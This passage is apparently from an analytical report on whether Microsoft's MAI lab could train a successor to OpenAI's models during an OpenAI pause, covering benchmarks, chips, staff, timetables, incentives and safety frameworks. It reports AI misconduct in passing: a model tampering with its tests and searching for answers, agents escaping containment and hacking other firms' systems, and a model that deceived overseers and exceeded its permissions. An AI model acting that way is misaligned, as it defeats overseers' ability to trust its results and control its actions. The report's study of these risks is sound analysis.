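Microsoft chose the tests and ran them. Infocity describes the results as internal, and *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (Aleinikov, 2026) discusses some scores from MSBench, whose name suggests that Microsoft built it. The prices include a 50 percent introductory discount, according to TecnoAndroid's *MAI Code 2, l’AI di Microsoft vicina a Opus 5.5*. The last column of the table shows the prices without the discount, assuming that it applies to both of Microsoft's models.

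| Microsoft's model | Compared with | Claimed quality | Claimed cost | Cost without the discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 5% | 10% |
| MAI Code 2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 98% | 40% | 80% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | GPT-6 Luna | Similar | 65% | 130% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Similar | 20% | 40% |

At the full price, MAI Code 2 would still cost a tenth as much as Opus, but only a little less than GPT-6.1 Sol. Sol was the top model in the GPT-5.6 family, but it ranks below Astra in the GPT-6 family. Microsoft's figures therefore put MAI Code 2 slightly below OpenAI's second-best line of models, in a comparison that covers only programming.

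A model with 96 percent of Opus's score could still fail considerably more tasks than Opus. If Opus solved 90 percent of the tasks in a test, the model would solve 86.4 percent. It would fail about 14 tasks in every hundred to Opus's 10, over a third more, and the extra failures would probably be among the hardest tasks. Results may also vary a great deal from one test to another. Aleinikov, a cloud engineer, writes of a "SWE-Atlas cliff", apparently a steep drop in the model's score on a different test of software work.

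In the one comparison Microsoft reports with human judges, a blind test of user interfaces and visualisations, people preferred MAI Code 2's work to GPT-6 Sol's in 64 percent of cases. That is a clear win, but judgements of such work depend heavily on taste, and Microsoft again organised the test.

No established independent evaluator appears to have published a score for MAI Code 2 or for any model built on MAI-Base-2. It is unclear whether Microsoft built MAI Code 2 on MAI-Base-2 or on something older and smaller. If it used the new base, the November results would give some evidence of how useful that base is in practice.

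### Cheap specialists and general frontier models

Microsoft has good commercial reasons to build models like these, because it runs AI features for a huge number of customers and most requests are fairly simple. A cheap model that usually succeeds can save a lot of money even if it fails more often than the best one. Suppose Opus costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 75 percent of the time, while a specialist costs 10 cents and succeeds 72 percent of the time. If the software can check each result and retry failures, a success costs on average about $1.33 with Opus and 14 cents with the specialist.

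Microsoft was already taking this approach before the November launch. In July, Nadella told investors that an earlier programming model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, matched GPT-5.6 at the most common Excel tasks and cost much less, Exame reports. Microsoft AI's *Optimizing the frontier* says that a small MAI image model cut computing costs in PowerPoint by up to 84 percent compared with OpenAI's. Microsoft also trains versions of its models for individual customers. Microsoft AI says that AT&T's version is better than GPT-6.1 Sol at analysing 5G networks and 50 times cheaper, and that Alaska Airlines' version classifies aircraft reports with 91 percent accuracy.

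These results are believable, because a model trained on one company's data for one job often beats a general model without that data. But they have little bearing on whether Microsoft could build a successor to OpenAI's best model. A specialized model that can't solve a problem at all won't solve it in a hundred tries, however cheap each try is. Few if any models can yet solve the problems that matter most for the speed of AI progress, such as designing a better training method.

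Nadella described Microsoft's aim by saying, "Outcome per dollar is the frontier." By that definition, Microsoft may well be at or near the frontier in some products. But a pause at OpenAI would be meant to slow how quickly the most capable models improve, and in capability Microsoft has shown a promising base model and a reasoning model still in training.

The specialist models help indirectly. They give Microsoft's researchers practice, provide realistic tasks for training, and free computing power that would otherwise be used to run larger models. But work on them could also take up the time of the people who would train a successor.

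Microsoft plans to license the weights of MAI-Base-2 to trusted partners, according to Exame. If it does, those partners could continue post-training the model themselves, and a pause would have to include them as well as Microsoft to stop work on it.

### Training during OpenAI's pauses

Microsoft pretrained MAI-Base-2 in August and September, the same two months in which OpenAI twice stopped parts of its own training. The run took 38 days, so it must have been under way at least from 24 August to 7 September. It therefore overlapped with at least the last days of OpenAI's hold on its largest reinforcement-learning run, which OpenAI lifted on 28 August. It may also have overlapped with the September pause, depending on when it started.

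The overlap shows that Microsoft's laboratory can keep working when OpenAI's stops. MAI has its own chips, software and data, and apparently nothing in its arrangements with OpenAI required it to stop too. This is a useful but modest result for Premise 4, because a laboratory that relied on OpenAI's engineers day to day might have had trouble finishing.

But Microsoft wasn't taking over work that OpenAI had stopped. A run of this size takes months to plan, so Microsoft must have settled the design and reserved the chips long before anyone knew that OpenAI would pause. The work was also different. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, whereas Microsoft was pretraining, a less risky stage that OpenAI may never have stopped.

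By November, Microsoft had moved a far stronger model than MAI-Thinking-1 into the stage that gave OpenAI so much trouble. MAI-Thinking-1 had already searched the internet for answers and tampered with its tests. As the new model improves, Microsoft may run into the problems that made OpenAI stop.

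## The people and the computing power a successor would need

Premise 5 is that Microsoft has the people and the computing power to build a successor. The closest thing to a test came in November 2023, when Microsoft feared for a few days that OpenAI would collapse. Although Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's models, it tried to hire OpenAI's staff. It has since built its own laboratory, but its largest known pretraining run used 16,000 chips, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000. If Microsoft had not already started work on a successor, it would probably need nine months to almost two years to produce one.

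### November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Microsoft said the same day that its long-term agreement with OpenAI gave it "full access to everything we need" (Nadella, 2023, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*). Luciano-Adams reports, from documents shown in court, that by the next day Nadella had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company to take in OpenAI's staff. On 19 November Nadella announced that Altman, Brockman and some colleagues would join Microsoft to lead a new research team. According to Windows Central, Microsoft also offered everyone at OpenAI a job and reportedly planned to put them in LinkedIn's San Francisco offices. Hundreds of employees threatened to go, and within days the board took Altman back.

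During the crisis Nadella told the podcaster Kara Swisher, "We have all the IP rights and all the capability." He added that Microsoft had the people, the computing power and the data, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft confident of its AI setup, CEO says, not reliant on OpenAI*. But Microsoft offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI, which it would have had much less reason to do if it could have done everything OpenAI did.

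Nadella gave a narrower account of the remark when he testified in May 2026. According to The American Bazaar, he said he had been trying to tell customers "that they can count on us", meaning that Copilot and other products based on OpenAI's models would keep working. Microsoft's licence and its own engineers were probably enough for that. So the remark and the job offers are consistent if Microsoft could keep OpenAI's existing models in service but doubted it could build the next ones alone.

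Nadella also feared losing Altman's team to Google or Musk's xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he testified, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. The offers don't prove that Microsoft needed the team, because a company may hire people just to keep them from a competitor. But Google and xAI had no licence to OpenAI's models, so Nadella evidently thought that OpenAI's researchers would be valuable to a competitor even if they brought no files with them.

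The offers also changed what happened at OpenAI. Helen Toner, who voted as a director to dismiss Altman, testified that Microsoft's involvement made the employees' threats to leave much more credible. That weekend, Kahn (2023), in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI*, argued that Nadella held the "trump cards" although Microsoft had no board seat. Microsoft could put similar pressure on OpenAI during a pause by offering jobs to researchers who wanted to keep working.

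Microsoft would probably attract fewer OpenAI employees during a pause than it would have in 2023, when they were following a popular leader whom the board had removed. If Altman ordered the pause himself, employees who agreed with him would have no reason to leave, and those who disagreed would have no obvious leader to follow. The 2023 episode is also a poor guide to how much Microsoft would need them now, because at that time its contract still barred it from pursuing AGI and Suleyman's division did not exist.

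### What the files leave out

Sociologists of science call the missing ingredient tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people have but haven't written down. At a language model lab, it includes recognising from a small change in the loss that a training run will fail in a few days, or knowing that a strange setting in the code avoids a fault in one type of chip. It also includes ideas that researchers tried and dropped, which neither the weights nor the code record. Suleyman used similar language about choosing data, referring to "the art and craft of training models" in *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models* (Albergotti, 2025).

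The best-known evidence that written instructions are not enough comes from outside AI. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. He found that none succeeded from written sources alone, and that those that succeeded had spent time with people who had already built one. Software is easier to copy exactly than a physical device, so the result probably overstates how hard it would be to reuse OpenAI's code. It applies better to large training runs, which also depend on thousands of physical machines that fail in unexpected ways.

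Microsoft's own hiring is more direct evidence. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the weights, training data and code of its OLMo language models, so Microsoft could have gotten them all for free. It still hired at least ten former Ai2 staff and researchers, including the core of the OLMo team, according to GeekWire. Microsoft must have thought they could offer something their published work didn't. Part of what it wanted was presumably talent for solving new problems rather than knowledge of old ones, but a company with only OpenAI's files would lack both.

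Missing know-how usually delays a capable team and raises its costs, but rarely stops it for good. DeepSeek and Moonshot came fairly close to the frontier without OpenAI's records, and MAI got its current training methods largely from published research. The delay and expense depend on how large an experiment must be to reveal a problem. Microsoft needed two trial runs, totalling about 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, to learn that it had drawn the wrong conclusion from small experiments about how much code to use. The 16,000 chips that trained MAI-Base-2 could repeat those two runs in about six days at the 27 percent of capacity estimated for that model. Learning twenty such lessons would take four months, as would learning two that each required runs ten times larger.

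### How know-how reaches Microsoft

Microsoft's most unusual source of know-how is its right to place staff inside OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra and Luciano-Adams differ on whether the later ratio of one in ten applies to all of OpenAI's employees or only to its engineers. The difference could be large, because OpenAI also employs many people in sales, legal work and support. OpenAI has grown to several thousand employees, so if the ratio applies to all of them, Microsoft could now place several hundred people there.

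A few dozen engineers on the right teams would learn a great deal about how OpenAI makes its models. But the companies haven't disclosed how many engineers Microsoft sent, which teams they joined, or whether Microsoft kept the right to send them under the new agreements of October 2025 and April 2026. An engineer who helps connect a finished model to Azure may never see a pretraining run. Since the two companies began to compete, OpenAI has also had good reason to keep Microsoft's engineers away from its most sensitive work. During a pause, any engineers still at OpenAI would have less to observe, and OpenAI might ask them to leave if it stopped supporting its partners.

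Microsoft has probably learned more about supercomputers than about models from its joint engineering with OpenAI. It designed and ran the supercomputers on which OpenAI trained its earlier models, so its Azure engineers know how to keep thousands of chips working on one job. They would keep that knowledge if OpenAI paused, but it may be growing out of date. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at its Stargate site in Texas, so OpenAI and its other suppliers may have the most recent knowledge of how to run more than 100,000 chips together.

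Microsoft can gain know-how faster by hiring. Suleyman arrived in 2024 with much of the staff of Inflection, his previous AI company, and has since recruited from OpenAI and Ai2. The senior Ai2 recruits include Hanna Hajishirzi, who led OLMo, and Ranjay Krishna, a specialist in models that handle both images and text. Hajishirzi, Krishna and Ali Farhadi are all keeping their university posts, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*. Microsoft may therefore not have all of their time.

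California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so OpenAI's researchers could move to Microsoft almost at once. Trade-secret law would still forbid them to use OpenAI's confidential methods without permission. If Microsoft's research rights survived April 2026, it may already have permission to use some of what a new recruit knows, whereas Google or Anthropic would risk a lawsuit for using it. The recruits would still need time to become a team, particularly if they had to learn unfamiliar software and work with Microsoft's data.

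### Two research staffs of unknown size

Neither company appears to have published a current count of the researchers who build its frontier models. Microsoft AI's recruitment page describes a "small but exceptional team" and a "lean, fast-moving lab", and advertises for people in pretraining, post-training and infrastructure. This is partly advertising, but a laboratory with as many researchers as OpenAI would be unlikely to call itself small or lean. OpenAI has also been building frontier models for much longer and has to staff several large projects at once. Its research staff is therefore probably larger, perhaps by several times, though nobody can check this from public figures.

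Microsoft employs many thousands of software engineers and could move some of them to MAI to work on data pipelines, practice tasks or fault recovery. It would have more difficulty finding employees who can design a pretraining run, because few engineers anywhere have done this at the largest scale.

The team's other duties reduce the number of people available to build a successor. In August 2026 GeekWire wrote that Farhadi, who heads the superintelligence team, had it focused almost entirely on building frontier-level models. But his priorities included both general models and models for particular fields, such as a healthcare model Microsoft is making with the Mayo Clinic. Farhadi said the team leaves much of its long list of possible projects untouched to stay focused. Microsoft could stop the specialist work during a pause, though its customers would be somewhat worse off.

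In March 2026 Microsoft gave the Copilot products to another executive so that Suleyman, its most senior AI leader, could concentrate on models, and Nadella promised the effort "the talent and compute" it needed, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft restructures AI division to chase superintelligence*. The promise is good evidence that the effort is a priority inside Microsoft, but Nadella attached no numbers to it.

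Head count is also a poor measure of how much a team can do. Ten people who have run large training jobs may be more useful than a hundred who haven't, and AI agents now write much of the code. With good agents, a small team can prepare more experiments than its chips can run, and then extra chips help more than extra researchers.

### The chips MAI has

Microsoft doesn't publish how many chips MAI controls. Suleyman declined to tell Fortune (2025) the number, and told Albergotti only that there was "an enormous five year roadmap". The best evidence is how many MAI has used in single training runs. It trained MAI-1-preview on about 15,000 H100 chips in 2025, when xAI had already used more than 100,000 for its Grok models. A year later it trained MAI-Base-2 on 16,000 GB200s, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026).

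A GB200 does roughly two and a half times as much arithmetic as an H100, so MAI's largest known cluster became a little less than three times as powerful in that year. Its competitors' clusters have grown faster. SpaceX's Colossus 2, the successor to xAI's earlier machines, has 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 chips, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. That is 34 times as many chips as Microsoft used for MAI-Base-2. (The comparison is somewhat unfair to Microsoft, because the owner of a site may divide it among several jobs, and MAI surely has chips that it didn't use for its largest run.)

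The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to complete two large pretraining runs. The times are based on chips as fast as a GB200 and clusters that achieve 27 percent of their capacity on average. The smaller run, of 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is ten times the estimate for MAI-Base-2, and the larger is close to Epoch AI's estimate for all of Grok 4's training.

| Chips | Comparable to | 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
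|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | MAI-Base-2's run | 375 days | 536 days |
| 50,000 | An intermediate case | 120 days | 171 days |
| 100,000 | GPT-6 Astra's run, at least | 60 days | 86 days |
| 550,000 | All of Colossus 2 | 11 days | 16 days |

The larger clusters would lose more time to failures and to moving data between chips, so the differences would be smaller in practice. But MAI could not sensibly train a successor of this size on the cluster it used for MAI-Base-2. The run would take a year, and by the end the design would be a year old and competitors would have better methods.

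Microsoft has far more chips than MAI, though most of them serve Azure's customers and Microsoft's own products. Azure offers a cluster in the same class as Nvidia's 10,240-chip GB300 machine, according to Hardwareluxx. A cluster of that class would take more than a year and a half to complete the smaller run in the table, so to finish sooner Microsoft would have to combine several of them or build a larger one.

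Microsoft could move some of the work of running models to its own chip, Maia 200, which would free Nvidia chips for training. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) reports that Maia runs models more efficiently, but Microsoft has not shown that it can pretrain a large model on the chip.

Maia might still help with reinforcement learning. In MAI-Thinking-1's largest reinforcement-learning job, 84 percent of the chips only generated answers, which is much the same work as serving customers. But generating answers on one type of chip and updating weights on another could worsen the small numerical differences that had already made Microsoft's training collapse, so Microsoft would have to test the combination carefully before relying on it for months.

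### Would a pause free OpenAI's chips?

OpenAI rents a great deal of computing power from Microsoft. Under the October 2025 agreement, it committed to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services, and the companies have announced no change to that sum since. If a pause left many of the machines OpenAI rents idle, Microsoft might be able to use them to enlarge MAI's cluster.

The companies haven't published a schedule, but if OpenAI spends the money evenly over seven years, it will spend about $36 billion a year. At an assumed $3 an hour, or about $26,000 a year per chip, that would rent roughly 1.4 million chips. If OpenAI used a tenth of them for the training that it stopped, the pause would leave about 140,000 idle, nearly nine times as many as Microsoft used for MAI-Base-2. The true figure for 2027 would probably be much lower, because some of the money pays for storage and other services,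 and Microsoft hasn't built many of the data centres yet.

Microsoft could take over machines that OpenAI left idle during a pause if OpenAI agreed to give them up, or if their contract lets Microsoft reclaim unused capacity. Outsiders don't know whether the contract allows this. In an ordinary cloud contract, a customer keeps the machines it reserves for as long as it pays, even if they sit idle. OpenAI could leave them switched off, use them to serve ChatGPT's users, or move its safety research onto them. The work it continued during its August pause also needed chips.

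OpenAI might hold on to the machines to keep its largest partner from using them for the work OpenAI had stopped. At the prices assumed above, 140,000 idle chips would cost about $3.7 billion a year, which OpenAI could afford more easily for a few months than for several years.

Microsoft has more freedom with capacity that it hasn't yet handed over. If OpenAI asked to delay a new data centre during a pause, Microsoft could give it to MAI instead. Once both companies agreed, the change would probably take weeks. Engineers would have to erase OpenAI's data, connect the machines to Microsoft's storage, install MAI's software and find faulty chips and cables before starting a long training run.

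Many of the machines would also be in the wrong kind of cluster for pretraining. Chips used to serve customers can also train a model, but large-scale training needs much faster connections between them. When a model is serving customers, only the chips that hold the same copy need to exchange data, perhaps a few dozen in one rack, so the operator can put separate copies in different cities. In pretraining, thousands of chips work on the same update. Groups of chips process different pieces of text, calculate how each weight should change, and combine the results before the next step.

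If two groups of chips each hold a full copy of a model the size of MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and store each proposed change in two bytes, each group has 5.6 terabytes of changes to share after every step. Sending them over a single 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take about seven and a half minutes. Over 100,000 steps, the chips would spend more than 500 days waiting. Training clusters avoid this delay by using thousands of fast connections in parallel, which Microsoft can't add to a serving site in a few weeks. Engineers can reduce the traffic by compressing the changes or combining them less often, but both methods can make the model learn less from each step.

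Machines used to serve models would be much more useful for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, since most of the work in reinforcement learning is generating answers. Each machine needs new weights from time to time but doesn't have to take part in every update. Microsoft could also use these machines for small experiments and for running AI research agents. So a pause might relieve a shortage of chips for post-training quite soon, but Microsoft would still have to wait for a suitable site for pretraining.

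### A timetable from a standing start

The timetable below begins on the day Microsoft decides to build a successor, with no run already planned. It assumes Microsoft pretrains a new base model with 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the computation used for MAI-Base-2, on 100,000 chips in the quick case and 50,000 in the slow one. That much computation may not be enough to beat OpenAI's best model, but a much smaller run would need large improvements in method to do so.

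| Stage | Quick case (months) | Slow case (months) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain chips and assign people | 1 | 4 | Microsoft redirects its own machines, or waits for OpenAI's or new ones |
| Experiments, data and software | 2 | 5 | A guess; longer if Microsoft must rediscover many of OpenAI's methods |
| Pretraining | 2 | 4 | The calculation above |
| Mid-training | 0.25 | 0.5 | 12 percent of the pretraining time |
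| Post-training | 3 | 6 | MAI-Base-2, still in post-training after about two months |
| Safety tests and preparation for release | 1 | 2 | A guess |
| **Total** | **9.25** | **21.5** | |

The second stage could easily take longer. Microsoft would need more text, and Microsoft AI (2026) used no ready-made open datasets for pretraining, though relaxing that policy would save time. Engineers would also have to make Microsoft's training software work on three to six times as many chips as before, and doubling the cluster for MAI-Base-1 had already caused trouble.

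Mid-training is short because it uses relatively little text. For MAI-Base-1, the text amounted to 12 percent of the pretraining tokens. Microsoft AI needed only 150 billion tokens and half the chips for the final phase, which taught the model to handle very long documents.

Post-training is harder to predict because it has no natural end. Republic World reported that MAI-Base-2 was still improving in late November. The team could release an early version after three months and carry on training, but that version might not beat OpenAI's last model.

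A serious failure would lengthen either case. If Microsoft found halfway through pretraining that its data mixture was wrong, it would lose one or two months and might have to repeat some experiments. Microsoft could save time by overlapping some stages. For example, researchers can prepare practice tasks for reinforcement learning while the base model is still training, and Microsoft could use a finished model internally while still preparing to release it.

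Microsoft probably wouldn't start from nothing, because a lab that has just finished one base model is normally planning the next. If the chips, data and design were ready on the day OpenAI paused, Microsoft could skip the first two stages, and the totals would fall to about 6 and 12.5 months. OpenAI's weights could help Microsoft test ideas and write code in the meantime, but wouldn't replace any of the later stages.

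Even in the quick case, Microsoft may be too slow to keep up OpenAI's pace. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the frontier would advance about 11 points in the quick case's nine months and 25 in the slow case. Microsoft could then release a model better than OpenAI's last one and still be well behind Anthropic or Google.

About five of the twelve months between the two cases come from obtaining chips and training on fewer of them. Six come from experiments and post-training, where Microsoft would gain most from experienced researchers. If a group from OpenAI joined early and Microsoft could lawfully use what they knew, they might save several of those six months, but they couldn't shorten the other five much without more chips.

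## Whether Microsoft would choose to carry on

Premise 6 concerns whether Microsoft would choose to continue OpenAI's work if it could, which would depend heavily on why OpenAI had stopped. Microsoft would very probably keep existing models in service and continue training its own through most pauses, because it has customers to serve and has joined no known agreement that would require it to stop. It is much less likely to rush to finish a model that OpenAI had publicly called too dangerous.

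### Why OpenAI stopped, and whether Microsoft would have to stop too

If OpenAI found a dangerous fault in one of its models, such as a tendency to deceive the people supervising it, anyone who ran that model's weights would face the same fault. A successor that MAI trained from random weights would not inherit the fault but might develop a similar one, since the two companies' methods have much in common. Microsoft would also have to know about the fault to pause because of it, and the published terms don't mention test results. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) says the two companies had jointly set capability thresholds that triggered a review before release. It is unclear whether they still do this.

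OpenAI might instead pause because its containment had failed, as it did in 2026. An agent escapes only if it tries to get out and a barrier fails. Microsoft has its own barriers, so a fault in OpenAI's network would not give MAI a reason to stop. But if Microsoft ran OpenAI's weights, it would be running a model that tries to escape. Anthropic has also disclosed that its agents hacked into other companies' systems, according to a Reuters report relayed in Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. If two laboratories with separate systems had the same problem, Microsoft should expect it too once its agents are capable enough.

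A law that limited AI training at all companies would bind Microsoft as much as OpenAI. An order against OpenAI, perhaps from a court after a break-in, normally would not bind Microsoft unless it also covered other companies that ran the same model. The US government seems unlikely to impose either at present. Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI chief* that in September 2026 President Trump called predictions of an AI catastrophe exaggerated.

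An agreement among labs would bind only the companies that joined it. Microsoft would gain the most by staying out, since its competitors would slow down while it kept its rights to OpenAI's models, so the others would probably insist that it join. But Microsoft could plausibly cite US antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, as an excuse to refuse. According to Herrera, AI executives have suggested that they would need the government's consent for a coordinated slowdown.

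Microsoft would be freest to continue if OpenAI stopped because it had run out of money. Microsoft would not have to respond to a safety warning, and many of OpenAI's researchers would be looking for work. If OpenAI went bankrupt, US law would generally let Microsoft keep using the technology it had already licensed, though Microsoft could not force OpenAI to deliver anything new. But Microsoft's investors might take the failure as a sign that frontier models aren't profitable, and object to spending more on them.

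### What Microsoft would gain and lose

In October 2025, Microsoft owned roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, a stake worth about $135 billion. Particle News, a news aggregator, puts the stake at 26.79 percent, or about $228 billion at the $852 billion valuation of OpenAI's funding round in early 2026. That figure is second-hand and will have changed since. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* calls Microsoft "a major shareholder" without giving a percentage. At the $852 billion valuation, a 10 percent fall in OpenAI's value would reduce the value of Microsoft's stake by about $23 billion.

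OpenAI also pays Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap that the companies did not specify, according to Ars Technica. Particle News reports a cap of $38 billion. If the cap counts only payments made since April 2026, OpenAI will reach it after $190 billion in sales, and Microsoft would then have no revenue share left to protect. Reaching the cap would take almost four years at $50 billion in sales a year, but less than two at $100 billion.

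To see how these interests combine, suppose a customer spends $100 on an AI service that costs $50 to run, whichever company provides it.

| | OpenAI makes the sale, cap not reached | OpenAI makes the sale, cap reached | Microsoft makes the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue share paid to Microsoft | $20 | $0 | – |
| Seller's remaining profit | $30 | $50 | $50 |
| Microsoft's 27% interest in OpenAI's profit | $8 | $13.50 | – |
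| Total value to Microsoft | $28 | $13.50 | $50 |

Microsoft does better when it makes a sale itself than when OpenAI makes it, and the difference grows once OpenAI reaches the cap. The example leaves out the cost of developing the model and Microsoft's profit on the chips it rents to OpenAI. During a long pause, some of OpenAI's customers would leave for Anthropic or Google, and Microsoft would get nothing from those sales unless it had a competitive model. So the stake gives Microsoft a reason to want OpenAI to do well, but not much reason to hold back while OpenAI is losing customers.

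Azure income could push Microsoft towards carrying on or away from it. OpenAI has committed to buy $250 billion of Azure services, and a pause alone would not end that commitment. As long as OpenAI could pay, Microsoft would have good reason to stay on friendly terms with it. If it couldn't, Microsoft would be left with data centres it had built for OpenAI, and training its own models would be an obvious use for them.

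Copilot's customers give Microsoft a strong reason to keep good models available, but a weaker reason to train a successor to OpenAI's models itself. In July 2026, Nadella told investors that every model is replaceable and that using several helps keep services running when Microsoft has to change suppliers, Exame reported. MAI's models already do some of the work in Excel, Outlook and GitHub Copilot, and Microsoft could cover much of the rest by buying more from Anthropic. But it would rely more heavily on a competitor, and Nadella has urged companies to avoid "becoming dependent on any one model provider", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Can’t be controlled by a handful’: Satya Nadella joins AI slowdown debate*.

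### Microsoft's promise to pause

In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft has promised that if it identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will "pause development and deployment" until its methods improve. The framework grew out of voluntary commitments that Microsoft and fifteen other developers made in May 2024.

Microsoft first gives its most advanced models general tests of skills such as reasoning, planning and software engineering. If a model shows frontier ability, Microsoft assesses it for five dangers and rates each as low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft may release the model if every rating is low or medium. If any rating is higher, Microsoft must add protections until that rating falls to medium or below.

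| Danger | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Gives an expert real help with a new threat, or a moderately skilled person with a known one | Gives an expert real help with a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known one much easier for an unskilled person |
| Cyberattacks | Gives an attacker of low to medium skill real help with highly disruptive attacks | Helps an unskilled attacker exploit major weaknesses, or lets well-funded experts attack hardened targets in new ways |
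| Autonomy | Does several days of general human work alone, or nearly all coding at expert level | Fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the labour cost |
| Loss of control | Not yet set | Not yet set |
| Harmful manipulation | Not yet set | Not yet set |

A successor to GPT-6 Astra would probably be rated a high or critical risk for cyberattacks, since Astra could already write working attacks on browser flaws. That rating would not prevent Microsoft from building the model. Microsoft could train it to refuse dangerous requests, monitor its users and release it to a small group first, then judge whether these measures had lowered the risk enough.

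Loss of control is the danger closest to the incidents behind OpenAI's 2026 pauses. In February 2026 Microsoft was still researching how to test for it and how much of it to accept. The general promise to pause covers this danger too, but Microsoft had set no level at which it would have to act. The timing of the tests is another weakness. Microsoft schedules the general ones during pretraining, after pretraining, after post-training and before release. The long reinforcement-learning runs that OpenAI suspended belong to post-training, so a model could go through weeks of such training before its next scheduled test. (Microsoft also repeats the tests at least every six months.)

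The framework is weaker still for models that come from OpenAI. It covers models that Microsoft builds, and requires tests on another company's model only if Microsoft fine-tunes it with more than a third of the computation used for the base. Microsoft could therefore serve Astra unchanged without assessing it under this framework, although Microsoft's broader AI rules would apply. If GPT-5.6 Sol's base took about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as Suleyman's remarks to staff imply, Microsoft could fine-tune it with up to 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP without having to test it, which is probably more than Microsoft used to pretrain MAI-Base-2. When Microsoft doesn't know how much computation went into the base, the limit is only about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so knowing more about OpenAI's models could let it do more fine-tuning without tests.

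Microsoft decides whether to release a model, which outside experts to involve and how to revise the framework, and OpenAI has no say in these decisions. Microsoft's executive officers, or people they appoint, make the final release decision under the oversight of internal auditors and the board. If Microsoft makes material changes to the framework, it must publish them within 30 days of adopting them.

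Outsiders have somewhat more power through the law. California requires large developers whose models take more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train to publish a safety framework and follow it. By the estimates above, MAI-Base-2 falls below that threshold, but a successor ten times its size would be well over it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The European Union's threshold is lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP, and its regulators can impose much larger fines or restrict sales in Europe. Neither law would require Microsoft to pause because OpenAI had. California's fines would be too small to matter much to Microsoft, but a lawsuit might force it to disclose its own test results.

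Microsoft has also interpreted an earlier promise loosely. In its voluntary commitments, Microsoft (2023) promised that independent experts would test any "new and highly capable" model it trained, including for dangerous capabilities. It released MAI-Thinking-1 without structured tests of that kind. Microsoft could say that the model was not capable enough to count, but it advertised the model as matching Claude Opus 4.6 on a programming test.

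### The code of conduct and Suleyman's limits

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) opened a six-week public consultation on a 37-page draft code of conduct for MAI's models. In the draft, Microsoft AI rejects a race towards general superintelligence that could get around human control, and accepts that its models may be less general, autonomous or capable as a result.

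Under the draft, a model must never resist correction or shutdown, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, it also must not hide its reasoning from the people reviewing it, and must fail a task rather than break a rule to finish it. These rules concern how a model behaves, so Microsoft could follow all of them and still train the most capable model in the world.

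The code would matter more if Microsoft wanted to use GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI withheld. OpenAI found that Astra was deceptive and exceeded its permissions, and the draft code forbids both. If Microsoft applied the code to a model it made from Astra's weights, it would have to correct these behaviors first. But the code is for MAI's models, and it is unclear whether a retrained OpenAI model would count as one.

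Microsoft had not yet used the code in training when it published the draft. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that the company planned to revise the text late in 2026 and use it to guide development from 2027. So the post-training of MAI-Base-2 began before the code applied. Microsoft AI is also preparing tests for 15 behaviours. Its first examples are artificial conversations, and one checks whether a model told to stop a file transfer does so without undoing finished steps unprompted. Tests like this would reveal little about how hundreds of agents behave when they run for weeks with network access. No one outside Microsoft can enforce the draft, although a regulator might act if Microsoft adopted the code and then misled customers about following it.

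Suleyman has been firm about control but vague about stopping. The Indian Express reported that he called the July attack on Hugging Face "a warning shot" and thought it was a good time for everyone to "take a breath". He told Herrera that coordination meant telling "responsible third parties" how capable models are, which a company could do without slowing down. He also listed obstacles to placing independent evaluators inside laboratories, such as finding a neutral organisation and agreeing on what it would do.

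Nadella went slightly further on 13 September, writing that AI is "not worth pursuing" unless it helps humanity and stays under human control, and that Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing". But neither man has given a test for whether Microsoft has lost control of a model, or is about to. NDTV's *'Not Worth Pursuing If...': Satya Nadella Joins AI Slowdown Debate* reads Nadella's post as a call for enough time to get safety right, not for a halt.

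### Agreements among the laboratories

Microsoft did not sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, although Nadella attended the lunch where the executives agreed to it, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Amazon did not sign either. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft does not appear to have explained why it did not sign.

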